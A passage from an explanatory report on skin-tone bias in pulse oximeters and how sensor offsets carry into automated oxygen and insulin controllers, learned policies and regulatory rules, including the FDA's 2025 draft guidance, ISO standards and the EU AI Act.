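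Limits on speed give people time to notice an error but do not remove it. The ventilator controller in *SOLVe* updates the oxygen every 20 seconds when SpO2 is below the target and every 100 seconds when it is above, so it is quicker to add oxygen than to withdraw it. But if the sensor's offset lasts, a slow integral controller brings the true SpO2 to the same wrong level as a fast one. The *SOLVe* controller also switches to pure oxygen when measured SpO2 falls below 85%. If the oximeter reads 3 points too high, the switch happens only once the true value is below 82%.

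Any limit protects mainly against large errors. In the earlier automated oxygen example, an offset of 1.5 points made the controller supply 15% less oxygen than the patient needed, but the amount supplied was still well within the range of normal treatment.

### Fallback modes and reference checks

A fallback mode is how a controller behaves when it can no longer rely on its sensor. The redesigned MCAS shuts off when its two sensors disagree, which is safe because the pilots can fly without it. An oxygen controller can't safely cut off a patient's oxygen, so it might hold the last flow rate and alert a nurse.

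The designer must also decide how far the two oximeters can disagree before the system uses the fallback. If each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between single readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A limit of 3 points would then trigger the fallback in 29% of comparisons even if neither sensor had an offset. Averaging four independent readings from each sensor reduces this to about 3%. An offset that both oximeters share, such as one caused by pigment, would still not trigger the fallback.

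*Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, a trial protocol, combines several of these safeguards. If the glucose reading is lost, the pump returns to a preset insulin rate within 30 minutes. The system also caps the insulin rate and stops delivery when the reading is at or below 77 mg/dL or falling quickly. Because a wrong reading is harder to detect than a lost one, participants also do a finger-prick test before breakfast and dinner and recalibrate the sensor if the two values differ by more than 54 mg/dL.

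An earlier protocol, *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, required recalibration only when the sensor read too high by that amount, an error that leads to too much insulin. Both rules came from computer simulations of the risk of low and high blood sugar. But the limit is wide enough to allow a sensor that reads 50 mg/dL too high, and an integral controller aiming for 110 would then push the true value towards 60. The automatic stop would not help, because it relies on the same sensor.

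For oximeters, the result of one blood sample can guide the decision to take another. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined patients with two samples on the same day. When the first SaO2 was at least 2.5 points below the oximeter reading, an estimated 34% of white patients and 28% of Black patients with a later reading of 98% had hypoxaemia. With an L of 20, another sample would gain 6.8 for white patients and 5.7 for Black patients even at that reading, far more than its cost of 1.

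If the first sample showed no occult hypoxaemia, the gain from another sample would be 0.5 for a white patient and 1.3 for a Black patient, based on the rates of 2.5% and 6.5% given earlier. These estimates may be too high for routine checks, because doctors chose which patients to test again.

### Training on simulated sensor errors

Developers can prepare a learned policy for sensor errors by adding them to its training simulator. This is a form of domain randomisation, which *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes as varying conditions such as friction, mass and sensor noise so that the policy learns to cope with all of them.

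In *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023), the simulator represents random error by drawing new sensor noise at every step, while the other conditions it varies stay fixed for a whole episode. To represent an offset, a simulator must draw an error once and keep it for the episode.

Robot experiments rarely isolate the benefit of simulated sensor error. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) trained a soft four-legged robot with noise in its simulated force, orientation and rotation readings. In simulation, the robot walked about 175% faster than it did with a policy that only imitated examples. But the faster policy was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how much the noise contributed.

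A policy that receives only the current reading can't determine the offset, even if the offset is fixed within each episode. Suppose the offset is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3 points. If too much and too little oxygen are equally harmful, the best policy subtracts 1.5 points from every reading. If each point too low does four times as much harm as each point too high, it subtracts 2.4. The policy has then learned a safety margin, which has the same drawbacks as one set by hand. To do better, it needs evidence about the individual patient's offset, for example from simulated blood samples that it can learn to order and use.

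*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) notes that learning methods cope better with conditions inside the range they trained on than outside it, so a policy trained on simulated offsets of up to 3 points may fail at 5. Widening the range can also hurt performance. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found that varying conditions uniformly produced some policies that performed inconsistently and below their potential. Training more often on the most informative conditions gave better results.

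The simulator must also reproduce how real errors occur together. If it gives two oximeters independent offsets, the policy learns to treat agreement between them as good evidence of accuracy. But both may read 2 points too high on a patient with dark skin, and the policy would then give their readings the most weight because they agree.

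## What regulators ask of sensors and of the systems that use them

Regulators usually review medical devices one product at a time. They check how closely an oximeter's readings match SaO2, and they review a separate application to check whether a ventilator or a warning program does what its maker claims. The FDA has proposed a limit on how far an oximeter's average error may differ between skin tones. None of the main rules specifically requires anyone to test how that difference affects the decisions of a system that uses the readings.

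### From the 2013 guidance to the 2025 draft

In March 2013 the FDA advised manufacturers to test each oximeter on at least ten healthy volunteers. It said at least two of them, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin, but it did not define "dark". An oximeter could meet the ARMS limit of 3 points and still be inaccurate for the volunteers with dark skin. For example, if the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points and the oximeter reads 3 points too high on average in two of ten volunteers, ARMS is only 2.4.

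Few manufacturers told the public how they had followed the advice. Sleep Review reports that Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues searched 767 public clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. They found at least one term in 4.1% of summaries from 1996 to 2012, 13.8% from 2013 to 2015, and 25% from 2016 to 2024. Many of the summaries that included a term described the volunteers only by race or as having "dark" or "light" skin.

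The count measures what manufacturers disclosed in summaries, which can leave out tests that took place. When the FDA reviewed the applications themselves, it found that more included skin pigmentation data after 2013, although manufacturers used different scales and hospitals choosing between products could not see the data.

In February 2021, two months after the Michigan letter, the FDA issued a safety notice to patients and clinicians. It listed skin pigmentation, poor circulation, cold skin and nail polish among the things that can make an oximeter inaccurate. In November 2022 a panel of outside advisers concluded that the differences in accuracy put patients with dark skin at greater risk, and asked for a lower ARMS limit and a standard way to assess pigmentation. A second panel broadly supported the FDA's plan for new tests in February 2024, and the agency published a draft, *Pulse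 Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the following January.

### What the draft asks manufacturers to test

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 10 or more | 150 or more |
| Volunteers with dark skin | 2, or 15% if that is more | At least 25% |
| Measure of skin tone | None specified | Monk scale and ITA |
| ARMS | Up to 3 points, or 3.5 for ear clips and reflective sensors | Below 3 points, including the upper end of the 95% confidence interval |
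| Difference in average error between skin tones | No limit | Below 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85%, and below 3.5 points from 70% to 85% |

An observer first matches each volunteer's forehead to one of the ten Monk shades. At least a quarter of the volunteers must fall into each of three groups: shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Staff then measure ITA with an instrument, both on the forehead and where the sensor's light enters the skin. For a finger clip, the second site is just behind the base of the nail.

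The instrument is used because observers can disagree about a person's shade. The ITA formula, applied to the draft's L* and b* values for the Monk shades, gives −20° for shade 7 and −55° for shade 8. A forehead at −40° lies between them, so the observer's choice of shade decides whether that person counts as dark-skinned. To limit the effect of this choice, the draft calls for at least half of the darkest group to have a forehead ITA of −50° or lower.

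Half of a quarter of the participants is only 12.5%, or 19 people out of 150. Michael Lipnick of the University of California, San Francisco, and his co-authors point out in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, a reprint of a *JAMA* article, that an oximeter could pass every test with so few people whose skin is dark by an objective measure. They would define all three groups by ITA.

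Each volunteer supplies about 20 to 24 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 readings, and the study needs at least 3,000 pairs in total. At least 30% of the pairs must come from each of three SaO2 ranges: 70% to 80%, 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This spread is a big advantage over hospital studies, where most patients' saturation is high and the effect of pigment is small.

The draft also makes it harder to pick favourable volunteers. Manufacturers should enrol people consecutively from those available, leave out anyone whose data they used for calibration, and account for every enrolled person in the analysis, including those with missing readings. But the draft recommends excluding people with uneven skin tone at the sensor site or on the forehead. Pologe and colleagues noted that many dark-skinned people have a finger that is much darker behind the nail than under it. A laboratory that applies the exclusion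 strictly could remove some of the people whose readings vary most.

### One device through the criteria

Suppose a manufacturer tests an oximeter on 150 volunteers, 50 in each Monk group. The total random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and for simplicity the offset is constant within each of the draft's two ranges:

| Monk group | Offset when SaO2 is above 85% | Offset when SaO2 is 70% to 85% |
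|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 5 to 7 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| 8 to 10 | +1.2 | +2.5 |

If half of the pairs come from each range, ARMS is 2.4 points. Its confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 2.5, so the oximeter passes the first test.

The second test compares the Monk groups. The largest difference is 1.0 point in the upper range and 2.0 in the lower. How precisely the study measures these differences depends on how much people within a group differ from each other. If their average errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the standard error of the difference is

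1.1 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.22

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.6 to 1.4 in the upper range and 1.6 to 2.4 in the lower. Both intervals are within their respective limits of 1.5 and 3.5.

The third test replaces the Monk groups with ITA at the sensor site and applies the same limits to the change in average error across 100° of ITA. If average ITA is 50° in the lightest group and −50° in the darkest, and the error changes steadily between them, the results are about the same as in the second test. The oximeter passes all three tests.

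The oximeter passed with some luck. In a study of this size, the measured difference in the upper range has to be below about 1.07 points for the whole interval to stay under 1.5. An oximeter with a true difference of 1.0 would pass only about 62% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true difference would have to be about 0.9 or less, so the test is stricter in practice than the limit of 1.5 suggests. If the manufacturer tested more people, an oximeter with a larger true difference could pass.

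The passing oximeter still misses dark-skinned patients more often than light-skinned ones when decisions depend on a cut-off. A rule that acts on readings of 92% or below misses patients whose true saturation is 90% about 18% of the time if they are light-skinned and about 34% of the time if they are dark-skinned.

### Does the draft test the right thing?

EXAKT found that differences of this kind barely affect ARMS. The draft keeps ARMS as a test of overall accuracy but adds the limits on differences, which addresses much of that criticism. However, the limits are generous. Scaled to 100° of ITA, the skin-tone gaps in EXAKT come to about 0.7 to 1.7 points if the effect is steady. Some of its models could meet the limit of 1.5 in a large enough study, even though every one missed low saturations at more than twice the rate on dark skin as on light skin. The comparison is rough because EXAKT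 measured ITA on the back of the hand and its patients were critically ill.

The draft's criteria do not include missed cases, although its study would produce the data to count them. At least 900 of the 3,000 pairs would have an SaO2 between 80% and 90%, and a manufacturer could report how often the oximeter read above 92% in those pairs for each skin-tone group. A hospital would learn more from those rates than from an average.

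Lipnick and his co-authors also doubt the limits themselves, which they say rest largely on preliminary data from one or two oximeters. They worry more about how manufacturers run their tests. Laboratories often warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and strengthens the signal. Since low blood flow appears to increase the effect of skin colour, warming could hide the problem the test is meant to find. The draft asks manufacturers to report the strength of the pulse signal, but it doesn't ban warming, and it lets manufacturers oversee their own studies.

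The most disputed change is the size of the study. Lipnick and his co-authors expect that only one or two manufacturers could soon afford to test 150 people, and that laboratories have little spare capacity. Prices might rise, which would matter most in places where oximeters are already scarce. Lipnick's group prefers a design that starts smaller and adds volunteers if the results are unclear. The draft allows such a design but sets no minimum size for it.

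*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* shows the danger of small studies. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compares 34 oximeters under existing and expected rules, using groups of 24 volunteers:

| Rules | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|
| International standard, 2017 | 28 of 34 |
| FDA guidance, 2013 | 22 of 34 |
| Expected revision of the international standard | 21 of 34 |
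| Expected FDA criteria | 1 of 34 |

Eighteen of the 34 oximeters could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers included. Only one oximeter passed in the last row, but 24 people are too few for the FDA's test, so the other 33 aren't necessarily badly biased. With eight people per group and the same spread as in the worked example, the standard error is 0.55. Even an oximeter with no difference between two groups would then stay within the 1.5-point limit only a little more than half the time. More oximeters passed when the groups were larger.

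### Labels, older devices and wellness products

An oximeter that meets the criteria could carry a statement that it has been found to "perform comparably across groups of individuals with a wide variety of skin tones". The FDA plans to list these devices on its website. For prescription oximeters, the label should also give the average error for each Monk group and across the range of ITA. Buyers could then see whether a device passed with a difference of 0.2 points or 1.0.

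According to the draft's sample warnings, a reading of 90% may mean an arterial saturation of 87% to 93%, and a change in the reading may be more informative than any single value. The advice about changes is good only if the offset between the reading and the true saturation is constant, and on dark skin it tends to vary.

Oximeters already on the market are a bigger problem because hospitals keep them for years. The FDA recommends that their manufacturers collect and submit data on skin tone, and it intends to review the data within 30 days if the manufacturer has changed only the label. Submission is voluntary, so a manufacturer that expects a bad result has little reason to do it.

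The draft sets out what the FDA would like to see, but none of it is compulsory, and a manufacturer may propose another way to meet the law. A company that ignores the guidance must still persuade the agency that its own evidence is good enough. The guidance is also unfinished, so the 2013 version remains in place. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the oximeter guidance on a list of documents "under construction", below both of the agency's priority lists. On 1 October 2026 the FDA moved the final version up to its second-tier list for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

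The FDA publishes second-tier documents only if resources permit, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development*. It generally aims to settle 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of the comment period and all of them within five. For the oximeter draft, those dates fall in March 2028 and March 2030. The FDA appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. Meanwhile, manufacturers have begun to cite skin tone when promoting new products, such as Medtronic's Nell-EQ.

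Even a final version would leave out many of the oximeters that people buy for themselves. The FDA doesn't review an oximeter's accuracy before sale if the company sells it for general wellness, sport or flying rather than medical use, though it may look the same as a medical one. Lipnick and his co-authors suggest printing the clearance on the oximeter, with a code that links to its test results.

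### The international standard and the British review

Outside the United States, manufacturers usually follow ISO 80601-2-61, the international standard for the safety and performance of oximeters. The FDA also recognises it, and takes the method for its volunteer study from the 2017 edition. That edition allows an ARMS of up to 4 points, so an oximeter with a random error of 2 points could read 3.4 points too high on everyone and still meet that limit.

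The planned revision adds a limit on the difference between skin tones. Lipnick and his co-authors say that it would define light, medium and dark skin by ITA, so observers would no longer have to judge which group a person belongs to. Judging by the 34 oximeters, the revised standard would also be much easier to meet than the FDA's draft, at least in small studies. An oximeter sold worldwide could then meet the international standard but not the American one.

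Margaret Whitehead of the University of Liverpool chaired a broader inquiry commissioned by the British government, the independent review of equity in medical devices. Its report, published in March 2024, covered AI and genetic risk scores as well as oximeters. The panel found extensive evidence that oximeters perform worse on darker skin. It found no NHS studies showing that this had affected patients' care, but thought American research made the potential for harm clear. It recommended that the medicines regulator (the MHRA) and the bodies that approve devices ask for enough clinical data to show that new oximeters are accurate on darker skin. It also advised clinicians to watch for changes in a patient's readings rather than rely on a single value.

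The government responded on the same day, saying that the MHRA was already asking applicants to explain how they would address bias and that the NHS had updated its guidance on the limits of oximeters. EXAKT has since provided British evidence on the devices, but not on what happened to patients who used them at home.

Since June 2025, regulations have also required manufacturers in Great Britain to monitor their devices more actively after sale and to report serious incidents sooner. The regulations apply to medical devices in general and do not limit how much an oximeter's error may differ between skin tones.

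### Who checks the whole chain

If a company builds an approved oximeter into a ventilator that sets the patient's oxygen, the FDA's draft guidance on oximeters applies to the ventilator's maker too. In it, the FDA asks the maker for the oximeter's earlier clearances and clinical studies, and for a test that the ventilator receives the oximeter's readings uncorrupted. A ventilator passes that test if it receives the 95% that the oximeter sends, even if the patient's true saturation is 92%.

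The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop control comes closer to testing the sensor together with the system that uses it. The FDA asks designers to consider whether the sensor is accurate, fast and reliable enough for automatic control, and how the system behaves when the sensor fails. But the guidance sets no separate test for skin tone, so a manufacturer could show good control of SpO2 without comparing arterial samples by skin tone, as the trials of automated oxygen did.

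The rules for glucose sensors are stronger because they are binding. In 2018 the FDA created a category for sensors that can send readings to insulin pumps and dosing software, and set conditions for them called special controls. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, a manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 70% are within 15% of the laboratory value and more than 99% are within 40%. Over the sensor's whole range, more than 87% must be within 20%. The manufacturer must also test the effect of common drugs and foods, and either show that the sensor works as well in children as in adults or say clearly on the label that it has not shown this.

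These conditions address known causes of error, such as paracetamol, but they could miss an unknown cause that affects few people. Suppose the sensor reads 30% too high in 5% of users, has no offset in the rest, and has a random error of 8% in everyone. About 89% of its readings are within 15%, 94% within 20% and 99.5% within 40%, so it would pass in a large enough study. An integral controller aiming for 110 would hold the affected users at about 85. The FDA's companion rules for interoperable pumps and dosing software require the makers of these products to agree with the makers of connected devices on who investigates and reports problems.

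In another draft, published in January 2025, the FDA asks developers of trained models to describe where their data came from, report performance for subgroups such as age, sex and race, and consider a plan for monitoring the model after sale. Testing by subgroup can reveal the effect of a biased oximeter only if the labels are outcomes or arterial samples, not readings from the same oximeter. Taylor reports that the final version of this draft is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, a tier above the oximeter guidance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

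The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Developers of "high-risk" systems must state what their data are supposed to measure, examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, and monitor the systems after sale. Where appropriate, they must also tell users how well the systems work for particular groups. A developer who took these duties seriously would have to ask whether SpO2 measures the same thing in every patient.

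The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and the later one is for AI in products that need outside approval under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

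Whether the Act applies also depends on how the software works, because it exempts programs that only follow rules written by people. The 94% cut-off in the opening example would probably be exempt, but a trained model that used the same reading could be covered. Existing EU law on medical devices partly fills this gap by requiring devices meant to work together to be safe in combination, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to test the combination across skin tones.

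| Rules | Binding? | Is error tested by group? | Is it passed on to the software maker? | Is it monitored after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA oximeter draft | No | Yes, by skin tone | On the label | No monitoring by skin tone |
| FDA closed-loop guidance | No | No separate test by skin tone | The designer must assess the sensor | General reporting rules |
| FDA glucose-sensor controls | Yes | Children and adults only | On the label | General reporting rules, with shared duties for connected devices |
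| FDA draft on AI devices | No | The model's error, not the sensor's | The developer describes the data | A monitoring plan is encouraged |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from 2027 and 2028 | Developers must examine data for bias | No specific duty to report a sensor's offset | Yes, for the AI system |

General reporting rules are a weak way to find an offset because someone must first suspect the device. The rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve their devices. Slides that the FDA prepared for its 2022 panel describe 99 reports that might have involved inaccurate oximeter readings. Three mentioned that the patient was African American, three mentioned skin pigmentation, and 83 had too little information to tell why the reading was wrong.

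Some software may be exempt from review. Under American law, a program that gives a clinician a recommendation is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the clinician can independently check the reasons for the recommendation. A program that displays "consider treatment, because SpO2 is below 94%" may meet these conditions, even though the clinician can check only the sensor's reading and not the patient's actual saturation.
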